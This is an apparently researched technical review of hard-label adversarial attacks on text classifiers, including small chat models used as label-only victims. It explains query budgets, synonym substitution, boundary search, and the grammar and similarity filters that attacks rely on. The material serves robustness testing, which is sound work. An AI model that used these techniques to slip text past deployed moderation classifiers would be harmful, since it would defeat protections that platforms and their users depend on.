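# Hard-label adversarial attacks on text classifiers: query efficiency and grammatical adversarial text

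## What a hard-label attack on a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative, spam or not spam. Shops and film sites use classifiers to sort reviews, and online platforms use them to flag abusive comments. Most are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and a small change of wording can make such a network choose the wrong label. Researchers call the reworded text an adversarial example if it causes this error and a human reader would still give it the original label.

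One of the shortest recorded hard-label attacks started with a complete film review, "strange and beautiful film", which Google's cloud language service labelled positive. Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, replaced "beautiful" with "resplendent", and the label changed to negative. The new word is slightly affected, but the review is still clearly positive to a human reader.

A hard-label attack tries to find such replacements using only the label the classifier returns for each text. Some papers call it a decision-based attack. The classifier under test is called the victim model, and each text submitted to it is a query. The people who develop these attacks mostly present them as a way to measure a classifier's robustness, and sometimes as a source of extra training examples to improve it.

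### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) explains that a single backward pass through the network is enough to rank every possible replacement. The attacker takes the dot product of the gradient with the change that each replacement makes to the input vector, and tries the highest-scoring replacements first. This ranking assumes that the error is close to linear around the text and that the other words stay the same. Roth and colleagues think that neither assumption usually holds, but that the search usually succeeds anyway.

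An attacker without access to a classifier's weights may still get its confidence scores. Suppose the classifier returns 0.91 for positive, and 0.74 after one word is changed. The label is the same, but the attacker now knows that the word matters and that the replacement brings the text closer to being misclassified. Score-based attacks use this information. One from *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) tries a word's synonyms in turn and, if none of them changes the label, keeps the one that lowered the score most. In the hard-label setting, the classifier would have returned only "positive" for both the original and the changed text, so the attacker could not have known whether the change helped.

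An attacker can also avoid querying the victim model by building adversarial examples against a substitute and hoping that they transfer, meaning that they fool the victim too. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) tested how well their own examples transfer in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*. Film reviews altered to fool BERT, a widely used language model, lowered the accuracy of two other networks only from 89.2% to 85.0% and from 89.8% to 86.9%. On SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same procedure lowered the accuracy of two other models from 86.0% to 53.0% and from 84.0% to 38.5%. Someone testing a particular classifier therefore can't rely on transfer, at least for reviews.

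### Where the problem came from, and how realistic it is

Label-only attacks on image classifiers came first, around 2018. In 2020, Saxena claimed the first such attack on text, and so did Maheshwary and colleagues, though the latter cited a 2017 attack that needed a generative network and access to training data. The method by Maheshwary and colleagues, published at the AAAI conference in 2021 and now usually called HLBB, starts from a text full of random replacements and works back towards the original. Most later attacks use it as a baseline.

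The hard-label setting better fits a platform user who posts a comment and learns only whether the platform allowed it than a customer of a commercial API. Saxena justified the setting this way, and the reasoning is sound. The standard argument is that real services return only labels, and Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *LBA* that most real-world APIs provide no confidence scores. That claim looks too strong, since Saxena had already pointed out that the language services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft provide them. Perspective, a toxicity classifier scheduled to close at the end of 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*), also returned scores. Hartmann and nine co-authors (2026) describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in language research.

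In 2022, Ye, Miao and colleagues introduced a limit on the number of queries in *TextHoaxer*, objecting that earlier work had allowed the attacker unlimited queries, whereas deployed systems usually restrict them as a defence. Google Cloud's language service allows 600 requests a minute and 800,000 a day. An attack that needs 1,000 queries for one text could make them within two minutes, so this quota hardly limits it.

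Price may matter more. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing*, the text-moderation feature bills each request in units of 100 characters, rounded up. A 215-word review has perhaps 1,290 characters, or 13 units, so a thousand queries of that length would be billed as 13,000 units for a single adversarial example. Guo and colleagues give another reason to limit queries, which is that sending many nearly identical texts may give the attacker away.

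### The task stated formally

Let x be a text of n words, f the victim model and f(x) the label it returns, which is correct to begin with. Each word has a candidate set, the replacements permitted for it, and an altered text x′ keeps or replaces each word accordingly. Sim(x, x′) measures how close the two texts are in meaning. If q is the number of texts submitted and B the query budget, the largest number the attacker may submit for one original text, the task is:

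maximise Sim(x, x′)

subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and q ≤ B.

The attacker can compute Sim on their own machine as often as they like. Only the check on the label uses up the budget.

Maheshwary and colleagues add a term to the objective that equals zero when the classifier's label is wrong and minus infinity when it is right, so a correctly labelled text is rejected however close it came to being misclassified. Saxena set a less demanding task, in which any wrongly labelled text will do if its similarity to the original reaches a fixed threshold. The difference affects the number of queries, because an attack that maximises similarity keeps querying after it has succeeded, to find a closer text. Guo and colleagues also include fluency in the objective.

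An attack that only has to meet the condition f(x′) ≠ f(x) is untargeted, because any wrong label satisfies it. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Roth and colleagues note that the two goals are the same when there are only two labels but differ for a classifier with ten topics.

The query budget B varies between papers. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allows 100 queries per text in its main comparison, whatever the text's length. Guo and colleagues set the budget by dataset, allowing 50, 100 or 150 queries for a one-sentence review and 400, 700 or 1,000 for a long one. They based these budgets on TextFooler, a well-known score-based attack that needed an average of 110 queries for the one-sentence reviews and 733 for the long ones. Their budget includes the queries spent on initialisation, the step that finds a first wrongly classified text, so it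 is directly comparable only with figures that also include those queries.

### Success, words changed and similarity

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack returns a text that gets a wrong label and meets the stated constraints. Saxena attacked a classifier that was right on 78% of 1,000 short film reviews, and accuracy fell to 18.9%. Of 780 correctly classified reviews, then, 591 changed label, and the success rate is 591 / 780 = 75.8%. Some papers report only the accuracy after the attack, and the same sum converts it. When Maheshwary and colleagues took BERT from 86.0% to 7.4% on short film reviews, the success rate was 78.6 / 86.0, or 91.4%. (Papers disagree about which altered texts deserve to count, a dispute that affects comparisons between methods.)

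The perturbation rate is the share of words in the text that the attack has changed. "Strange and resplendent film" differs from the original in one word of four, a rate of 25%. Maheshwary and colleagues discard any adversarial example above 25%, so they allow only one replacement in a four-word review. In a 215-word review, one replacement is less than half a per cent. A low rate on a long text can therefore still mean a fair number of edits. Saxena's 3.1% on long reviews is between six and seven words, while 12.1% on 20-word reviews is two or three.

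Semantic similarity is a proxy for whether two texts have the same meaning. An encoder turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers; most of this work uses the Universal Sentence Encoder. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Identical texts score 1. For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so their similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96.

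It is safer to compare these similarity scores within one paper than across papers. For long film reviews, Maheshwary and colleagues report an average of 0.89 with 3.1% of words changed, whereas Guo and colleagues report 0.97 with 4.2% changed. Both used the same dataset and victim model, and both name the same encoder. The methods and the sampled reviews differ, which may account for some of the gap.

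### The usual datasets and victim models

Five datasets recur. The lengths and accuracies below come from Maheshwary and colleagues, who ran each attack on 1,000 test texts.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Labels | Average words | BERT accuracy | WordLSTM accuracy | WordCNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Sentiment of one sentence from a film review | 2 | 20 | 86.0% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
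| AG News | Topic of a news item | 4 | 43 | 94.2% | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| Yahoo | Topic of a question with its top answer | 10 | 150 | 79.1% | 73.7% | 71.1% |
| Yelp | Sentiment of a customer review | 2 | 152 | 96.5% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | Sentiment of a whole film review | 2 | 215 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 89.2% |

Later groups often reuse the same test texts, which makes results easier to compare, but there are small differences. Liang and colleagues give the average length as 18 words for MR and 133 for Yelp, although they took both datasets from the HLBB release. Guo and colleagues sample 500 texts per dataset instead of 1,000.

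WordCNN and WordLSTM are small networks that predate large pretrained models. Both start from a fixed vector of 200 numbers for each word. WordCNN detects patterns in runs of three, four and five neighbouring words, while WordLSTM processes the text word by word in both directions and keeps a memory of the words it has processed. BERT is pretrained on a large body of text, where it learns general patterns of English, before it is trained on the classification task. Its representation of a word depends on the surrounding words.

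A chat model can also be the victim if it is instructed to return only a label. Guo and colleagues attacked LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters, and a model they call GPT-4o, though they list a "mini" version. Liang and colleagues attacked Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, and left out texts that a model refused to classify. All of these models are smaller or older than the systems companies were deploying by late 2026, so the results provide little evidence of how well the largest current models would resist.

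High success rates against chat models are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the model was before the attack. Liang and colleagues report 93.5% success on Yahoo against Qwen2.5 without training for the task. The model classified only 23.7% of the unaltered questions correctly, with ten topics to choose from, so it was too inaccurate for practical use. If the success rate counts only texts that the model first classified correctly, it covers about 237 texts in a thousand. After training on the task, the same model reached 64.0% accuracy, and the attack's success rate fell to 46.2%.

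## Why discrete text makes label-only search hard

Hard-label attacks work well on images because an image can change by any amount, however small. An attacker can get as close as they like to the point where the label changes, then use the labels of nearby images to choose which direction to move in next. Text changes only in whole words, so neither step works in its original form.

### How an attack on images uses labels

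Suppose an attacker has a photo that the classifier labels correctly and another image, perhaps random noise, that it labels wrongly. The attacker mixes the two in equal parts and uses the label of the result to tell which half of the line between them contains a change of label. Repeatedly halving the remaining part in this way is called bisection. Ten queries locate the change to within 1/1,024 of the original distance. The surface where the label changes is called the decision boundary.

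Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*) starts from wrongly labelled noise and walks randomly along this surface. Each step goes sideways, at a constant distance from the original photo, and then slightly towards it. The attack keeps a step only if the label stays wrong. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label, and if far fewer do, the attack shortens them. The resulting images were about as close to the originals as those from attacks that use gradients. But against ResNet-50, a standard image network, the attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image, though the changes became almost invisible much sooner.

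Boundary Attack throws its rejected steps away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used them to estimate a gradient. From a point x on the boundary, their attack takes a small step of size δ in each of B random directions u₁, …, u_B. It sets φ to +1 where the label is wrong and to −1 where it is right, and computes

(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b.

The sum adds the directions that lead to a wrong label and subtracts the others, so the result points roughly straight across the boundary. The attack moves that way, bisects back towards the original photo, and repeats the process from the new boundary point. The proof that the estimate approaches the true gradient direction as δ shrinks assumes that the classifier's scores change smoothly. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photos, 1,000 queries brought the median change below 3 of 255 brightness levels. Boundary Attack's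 median distance was five times as large after the same number of queries.

Current image attacks still either sample at random or estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, according to *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026). A method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 by Xu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, searches for the direction in which the boundary lies nearest to the original. Measuring the distance in one direction takes a whole bisection, but comparing it with a neighbouring direction takes a single query. The attacker goes equally far in the new direction, and if the label there is wrong, the boundary is nearer that way. The method also carries momentum over from earlier moves. Against a large image network, a variant that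 searches a reduced set of directions brought the mean distance from 25.0 after 2,000 queries to 3.9 after 10,000, while HopSkipJump went from 44.5 to 11.7. A distance of 3.9, spread evenly over the image, is about two brightness levels. (Without the reduced set, the new method was slightly behind HopSkipJump at 2,000 queries and reached 9.3 at 10,000, so much of the gain comes from the reduction.)

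### What fails when the input is words

No sentence lies halfway between "strange and beautiful film" and "strange and resplendent film". An attacker can average the vectors of the two adjectives, but the average is not the vector of any word, and the victim model accepts only text. The attacker also can't start from just any text with the wrong label. In *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack on images, the attacker has at least one image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. A negative review is of little use as a starting point for attacking a positive one, because replacing words with synonyms won't turn one into the other.

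Attackers can still use a coarse form of bisection on text. If an attacker has replaced 16 words and the label is wrong, they can restore eight and query again. By halving the range each time, they find after four queries a point where restoring one more word brings back the correct label. But the point they find depends on the order in which they restore the words, and the smallest step is still a whole word.

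Estimating a gradient fails for a related reason. If an attack takes a small step from a word's vector and then rounds to the nearest permitted word, every step shorter than d/2 leads back to the original word, where d is the distance to the closest alternative. HopSkipJump begins with 100 small random steps, so here it could submit the same text 100 times and receive the same label each time. Its refined estimate subtracts the average result from each result to reduce noise, which in this case leaves zero. Longer steps do reach other words, and some text attacks move through the space of word vectors in this way. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attacker must still turn the estimated direction back into an actual synonym.

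Trying real words one at a time avoids the rounding, but most replacements leave the label unchanged. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) took sentences that a BERT classifier labelled correctly and replaced each word in turn with every word in the classifier's vocabulary of about 30,000. For 90.9% of sentence-word pairs on AG News and 83.8% on MR, no position changed the label. The share of individual replacements that fail must be at least as high, since a pair counts as a success if even one position works. The replacements did not have to preserve the sentence's meaning, and I expect synonyms to change the label even less often.

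The same experiments also show that changing a single word is often enough. TextFooler changed only one word in 49.2% of its successful attacks on MR and 17.0% of those on AG News. A single-word attack by Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues succeeded on 93.5% of MR sentences and 82.7% of AG News items. It chose from 50 words that change the label unusually often, and finding those words required the classifier's gradients. A hard-label attacker can target the same weakness but has no gradients to build that list.

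Labels become more useful once the text is misclassified. In *TextHacker*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) observed that further replacements then reveal which words matter, because some of them restore the correct label. Text in this state is as close to the decision boundary as discrete text can get, which is one reason many hard-label attacks begin by replacing words at random until the label is wrong.

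### The number of texts and the information in a label

If each of W words has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W possible texts, counting the option of leaving each word unchanged, as Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) note in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*. HLBB starts with up to 50 synonyms per word, then removes those with the wrong part of speech. Ten replaceable words with 50 candidates each give 51^10, or about 1.2 × 10^17, texts.

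Limiting the number of changed words still leaves many candidates to search. If each word in a ten-word text has 50 possible replacements, there are 500 ways to change exactly one word, 112,500 ways to change two and 15 million ways to change three. An attacker with a budget of 100 queries can try only a fifth of the single-word changes.

A label from a two-class model carries at most one bit of information. Singling out one text among 51^10 therefore takes at least 57 queries in the worst case, because 56 labels can distinguish at most 2^56 texts, which is fewer than 51^10. With more classes, each label can carry more information, and the minimum falls to 29 queries for the four topics of AG News and 18 for the ten of Yahoo.

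An attack could succeed in 57 queries only if every query split the remaining possibilities almost evenly. Boundary Attack comes close by adjusting its sideways steps until about half of them remain adversarial. An attacker who changes single words in a correctly classified text has no comparable control. If one replacement in a hundred changes the label, each answer provides about 0.08 bits on average, so obtaining 57 bits would take about 700 queries.

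An attacker may still need only a few queries to find *some* adversarial text, because many combinations may change the label and only one is needed. If one permitted text in a thousand changes the label, about 10^14 texts do, and random sampling finds one after 1,000 queries on average. If one in ten does, the average is ten queries. HLBB's high success rate on short reviews suggests that wrongly labelled texts are often easy to find, since each success began with random replacements that changed the label.

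Finding the *most similar* adversarial text is much harder. Ranking texts by similarity requires no queries, but any text the attacker hasn't submitted could be adversarial. Without assumptions about the model's behavior, the attacker can be sure they have found the most similar one only after testing every text that ranks above it. Practical attacks return the most similar adversarial text they find within the query budget.

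### Replacements that work only together

A classifier might compute a score and answer "positive" whenever the score is above zero. Suppose a review scores 1.0 and each of two replacements would lower the score by 0.6. Either one alone leaves the score at 0.4 and the label positive, but both together lower the score to −0.2 and make the label negative. The effects on the score add up, but the attacker sees only the label, which doesn't change until both replacements are in place. If only one of the 112,500 possible pairs worked, finding it by trying pairs in random order would take about 56,000 queries on average.

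Real networks don't necessarily add up the effects of separate word changes. In BERT, for example, the effect of replacing a word can depend on whether a nearby word has changed. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) found that two older types of network resisted changes better when a text contained several strongly positive or negative words. This fits the idea that the label then depends on several words, so changing one is not enough to flip it.

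Such combinations can also trap a search. Suppose replacements A and B together change the label, and so do C and D, which preserve the meaning better. An attack that has found A and B cannot undo either one without restoring the original label. It may be able to add C and D and then undo A and B, but the intermediate text has four changed words and is probably less similar to the original. An attack that accepts only improvements in similarity would reject that intermediate text.

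Requiring grammatical text can also prevent an attack from reaching some texts by changing one word at a time. "An amusing film" and "a funny film" are both correct, but changing one into the other a word at a time produces either "an funny film" or "a amusing film" along the way. If the attack permits only grammatical texts, no sequence of single replacements among these words connects the two phrases. The same happens where a noun and its verb must change from singular to plural together. The attack can therefore miss good texts unless it sometimes changes several words at once or tolerates an ungrammatical step.

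### What confidence scores add

A score-based attack can find out which words matter before it replaces any of them. *BufferSearch* (2023) sets out the calculation it takes over from TextFooler. If deleting the word w from a text X leaves the label y unchanged, the importance of w is

I(w) = M_y(X) − M_y(X without w),

where M_y is the model's confidence in y. A 20-word review takes 21 queries, one for the full text and one for each deletion, and the attack then starts with the words whose removal lowered the confidence most. In the example of the two replacements, it would have seen each of them lower the score and kept both.

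A hard-label attacker could submit the same 21 texts, but would usually receive the same label 21 times, which gives no ranking. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as the main obstacle to using score-based methods with labels alone. To get around it, the method masks several words at once and assumes that their contributions add up, which is only an approximation because words interact.

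The score-based ranking has weaknesses too. Maheshwary and colleagues object that deleting a word changes the text's meaning, that confidence may drop because the sentence is damaged rather than because the word is missing, and that the method takes many queries for long texts. They instead combine a score from a separate network, trained on other data to estimate how much attention each word should get, with a score based on the victim model's confidence after a sample of replacements. Their method used 75% fewer queries than earlier attacks on average, and its success rate was less than two percentage points lower. A hard-label attacker could use the separate network, which needs no queries to the victim model, but not the score based on confidence.

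## Choosing the permitted changes and enforcing grammar

Before sending the first query, an attacker has to decide which changes to allow. This choice determines how many replacements are available for each word, and therefore how many texts the attack has to search. It also affects whether the result counts as an adversarial example. If "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly doubt it" and the label changes from positive to negative, the new text is not an adversarial example, because the classifier has labeled it correctly.

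An attack can insert, delete, reorder or replace words, and Roth and colleagues describe replacement as by far the most popular choice. Allowing any word as a replacement would change the label most often, but the text would usually become ungrammatical and lose its meaning. Most attacks therefore take candidates from a source of likely synonyms and then filter them. Neither step involves the victim model, so hard-label attacks can use the same sources and filters as score-based ones. Most published tests of these sources and filters used score-based attacks.

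### Where candidate words come from

Counter-fitted word vectors are a common source of substitutes. Ordinary word vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together, including opposites such as "fast" and "slow". Counter-fitting moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. The attack then takes the nearest words as candidates, often only those above a minimum cosine similarity. Each word has a single vector, however many senses it has, so the candidates can include words related to the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, list the 30 nearest words for "sets" in a headline about a team that sets a launch date, including "betting", "gambling" and "toys".

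WordNet, a lexical database, groups synonyms by sense. It lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. Attacks usually merge these lists, so all three words become candidates to replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", although only "commend" keeps the meaning. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS, a score-based attack, had replaced in AG News items using WordNet. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense and 75% in a wrong one. In one item, PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a statement that a scientist had analysed a politician's blood. An automatic tool identified the sense of each original word, and its mistakes will have affected these percentages.

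HowNet describes the senses of words with sememes, which are basic units of meaning. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library of text attacks with a HowNet option, which permits a replacement that has the same part of speech and sememe as the original word. This can be a looser condition than synonymy, because two words may share a sememe but otherwise differ in meaning. Roth and colleagues add that attacks using WordNet or HowNet often can't identify the sense in which a word is used, and that the filters meant to correct this don't work very well.

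A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. The attack either hides "recommend" and takes the most probable words for the gap, or leaves the word visible and takes the model's alternatives for that position. Roth and colleagues favour this method because the candidates fit their context and are seldom rare words. The attack must rerun the model for every text, but Roth and colleagues think the better candidates usually justify the extra computation. However, a probable word can differ in meaning from the word it replaces, as when "doubt" replaces "recommend" after "I highly", where both fit equally naturally.

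Chiang and Lee compared counter-fitted vectors with both uses of BERT. They took the words that TextFooler had changed in AG News items, collected 30 candidates for each, and used WordNet to sort the candidates by type. The table gives the average number of each type among the 30.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Another form of the same word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
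| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

These counts probably understate the quality of all three sources somewhat, because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the words in the last column. Even if there were ten times as many good synonyms as these counts show, most candidates would be unusable, and the result would depend on the filters.

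### How many candidates, and how similar

HLBB's limit of 50 candidates per word is typical. The settings below are for score-based attacks and come mostly from Chiang and Lee's list. TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Candidates per word | Minimum similarity of words | Minimum similarity of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | Counter-fitted vectors | 8 | 0.75 | none |
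| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 50 | 0.5 | 0.878 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 48 | none | 0.7 or lower |
| A2T | Counter-fitted vectors or BERT | 20 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| CLARE | A small masked language model | about 42 | none | 0.7 |
| TFAdjusted | Counter-fitted vectors | 50 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

The genetic attack's own threshold is a maximum squared distance of 0.5 between the two word vectors. For vectors u and v of length 1, separated by an angle θ,

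‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so a squared distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.75. Papers that state a distance and papers that state a similarity may therefore be applying the same rule.

The thresholds for whole texts are harder to compare. TextFooler encodes a window of 15 words around each replacement, whereas BERT-Attack encodes the entire text. One replacement makes up a larger part of a 15-word window than of a 215-word review, so the same threshold is stricter for the window. Also, if an attack compares each new text with the version from the previous step instead of the original, every replacement can pass the threshold while the text drifts far from the original.

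A similarity threshold is a weak check on grammar. Chiang and Lee replaced words with other forms of the same word, such as the wrong tense, and these texts had higher similarity scores than texts with true synonyms. Even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more.

### What a constraint can require

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides the constraints on an adversarial text into four kinds and illustrates them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the constraint on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" violates the one on grammar. A version full of misspellings and stray symbols violates the constraint on overlap, which limits how many characters or words may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee"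 keeps the meaning and is grammatical enough, but it violates the fourth constraint, non-suspicion, because a reader may suspect that someone has altered the line. Non-suspicion depends on the context, since a phrase that looks normal in a child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

TextAttack's documentation also has classes for meaning, grammar and overlap, but its fourth class restricts which words the attack may change. For example, it can protect very short words or words the attack has already changed. The documentation has no class for suspicion, which Morris and colleagues measured by asking people whether a text was real or computer-altered.

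An attack can enforce grammar before, during or after the search. Five altered versions of "I highly recommend it" show what each check can do:

- "I highly commend it" is correct and keeps the meaning, but is unusual.
- "I highly urge it" has a verb of the wrong sense.
- "I highly recommends it" has the wrong verb form.
- "I highly recommendation it" has a noun where a verb belongs.
- "I highly doubt it" is perfectly natural and reverses the meaning.

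### Filters before the search

Stop words are frequent words such as "the", "it" and "of" that carry little meaning alone but connect the other words in a sentence. Every ready-made attack in TextAttack leaves them unchanged. In the example, "I" and "it" are stop words, so the attack can change only "highly" and "recommend". The filter prevents errors in the stop words but doesn't check the replacement for "recommend", so all five versions pass.

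A part-of-speech filter labels the original word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and removes candidates with a different label. It should remove "recommendation" unless it lets nouns and verbs replace each other, as TextFooler and TextAttack's default filter do. TextAttack's default filter also uses coarse labels that don't distinguish between verb forms, so "recommends" passes too. Even the strictest filter accepts the verbs "urge" and "doubt", and the noun "lineage" as a replacement for "blood".

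In one film review, TextFooler makes three such errors in a row, changing "forces us to confront" to "vigour we to confronted". A noun replaces a verb, a pronoun is in the wrong case, and the last verb has the wrong form. A filter accepts all three replacements if it uses coarse part-of-speech labels and allows nouns and verbs to replace each other.

A filter on inflection uses finer labels, which distinguish a base form from a past tense or a singular noun from a plural. The attack can discard candidates in the wrong form, or keep a useful synonym by converting it, as from "commends" to "commend". The filter catches "recommends" but still passes "urge", although English speakers normally urge a person to do something, not a film. A new word with the same form as the old one may also not fit its neighbours. For example, replacing "amusing" with "funny" turns "an amusing film" into "an funny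 film".

The inflection filter becomes more important when the similarity threshold for words is high. Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Cosine similarity scored 0.980 against antonyms and 0.627 against synonyms of the wrong sense, but only 0.433 against other forms of the same word. The vector for "recommend" therefore tends to be closer to "recommends" than to "commend", so raising the threshold tends to remove good synonyms before it removes wrong verb forms.

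### Checks on each candidate during the search

Some checks need the whole altered text, so the attack runs them on each candidate as it searches. TextAttack, for example, can check grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program that has thousands of hand-written rules for English, supplemented by statistics on unusual word sequences. It counts the errors LanguageTool finds in the original and altered texts, and rejects the candidate if the number rises by more than a set limit. This way, mistakes already in the original don't count against the attack.

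LanguageTool catches well-known patterns, such as "they does", "can't compares" or "a" before a plural noun, but it is much weaker on verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News items in which it had found no errors and changed the verbs by a rule that always makes the sentence ungrammatical. They altered 4.37 verbs per item on average, and LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors, so it missed at least three quarters of the changes. One item that passed without an error said that Michael Phelps "winning the gold medal" and "sets a world record". News headlines have unusual grammar, which may make them harder to check than ordinary prose. The MR reviews are in lower case with spaces around punctuation, and Morris and colleagues note that a rule-based checker has trouble parsing some of them.

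LanguageTool may or may not flag "I highly recommends it", because the adverb separates the pronoun from its verb and a rule may check only adjacent words. There is no error for it to flag in "doubt".

A language model offers a graded judgement instead of a list of errors. If p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th word after reading the words before it, the perplexity of a text of n words is

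exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ)).

Suppose a replacement is 100 times less probable than the original word and the other probabilities stay the same. In a four-word sentence, perplexity rises by a factor of 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. In a 215-word review, it rises by only 2%, which no sensible threshold would catch. Checking only the replaced word is therefore more useful for long texts than checking the whole text.

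TextAttack's check uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare the probabilities of different words at the same position, given the same preceding words. "Recommends" and "recommendation" are both improbable after "I highly", so a reasonable threshold should remove them. But GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it, so the check misses errors that appear only later in the sentence. For example, if the attack changes "the film is" to "the films is", "films" is still probable after "the", and the error only becomes apparent at "is".

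A low-probability word can also be grammatical. "Commend" is much rarer than "recommend" in this phrase, while "I highly doubt it" is a stock expression, so the check may well discard "commend", the only good candidate, and keep "doubt", which reverses the meaning. The check could also discard "resplendent" in the film review that Saxena attacked. There is still some reason to penalise rare words, since Roth and colleagues point out that they tend to look suspicious to readers, but a tester who cares only about grammar and meaning would want a looser threshold.

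The genetic attack of 2018 ranks its candidates instead of applying a fixed threshold. TextAttack's version takes eight neighbours of the word and keeps the four to which a language model assigns the highest probabilities. A ranking adapts to texts that are unusual throughout, but four candidates still pass even if all eight are poor.

A linguistic-acceptability model classifies sentences as well-formed or ill-formed. TextAttack's default is a BERT model trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or not. The check requires the altered text to have about as many acceptable sentences as the original. Such a model can take into account the structure of the whole sentence, and it should reject "I highly recommendation it" and probably "I highly recommends it". Unlike a strict probability threshold, it should accept "commend", but it will also accept "doubt".

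Counting acceptable sentences also misses some grammatical damage. If the original is a headline that the model already labels unacceptable, further damage cannot lower the count. If the tester allows the count to fall by one, a one-sentence review can never fail.

An attack that must satisfy a checker tends to find errors the checker misses. TFAdjusted's output must pass the grammar checker LanguageTool, and its replacement words must meet a high similarity threshold. Chiang and Lee found that when TFAdjusted attacked BERT on AG News, 43% of its replacements were other forms of the same word, compared with 5% for TextFooler. Most such changes are ungrammatical. For example, one altered news item ended with turmoil in the "world oil marketed". The high similarity threshold favoured these changes, and LanguageTool did not catch them. Chiang and Lee recommend testing checking tools on deliberately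 damaged sentences before using them in an attack.

### Rejecting the finished text

The simplest method is to check the text after the attack finishes and discard it if it fails. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, run up to three hard-label attacks in sequence on the same original. They accept a text if the classifier mislabels it, at most 10% of its words have changed and its similarity to the original is at least 0.9. Otherwise they discard it, and the next attack starts from the original with the remainder of the 1,000 queries. Because of the 10% limit, sentences of fewer than ten words cannot be attacked.

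These conditions don't include a grammar check, and one accepted film review begins "coldly are now two signs". Two earlier attacks in the sequence produced the same sentence with "harshly" and "roughly" instead of "coldly". All three versions changed the label and are equally ungrammatical, but only the "coldly" version met the conditions. Since the texts differ only in that word, their similarity scores must have made the difference. LanguageTool or an acceptability model could have been added here without otherwise changing the attacks.

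Checking grammar at the end of the search, rather than during it, lets the attack pass through ungrammatical texts on its way to a grammatical adversarial one. But if the check rejects the final text, the attack has already used its queries. An attack can reduce the number of wasted queries by saving every misclassified text it finds and checking them all, not just the one most similar to the original.

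### What the checks cost

Like the similarity score, all these checks run on the attacker's machine and use no queries, though those that use a language model take computing time. Guo and colleagues therefore decide whether a candidate is worth accepting before they query it.

The main drawback of a filter is that it can remove candidates that would have changed the label. Suppose a word has 50 candidates, five of which would change the label. An attack that tries them in random order needs 8.5 queries on average to find one. If a filter removes 40 useless candidates and keeps all five, the average falls to 1.8. If it leaves 30 candidates, only one of which changes the label, the average rises to 15.5. If it removes all five, the attack must change more words or fail. Filtering can therefore reduce or increase the number of queries, depending on how many label-changing candidates it removes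 along with the useless ones.

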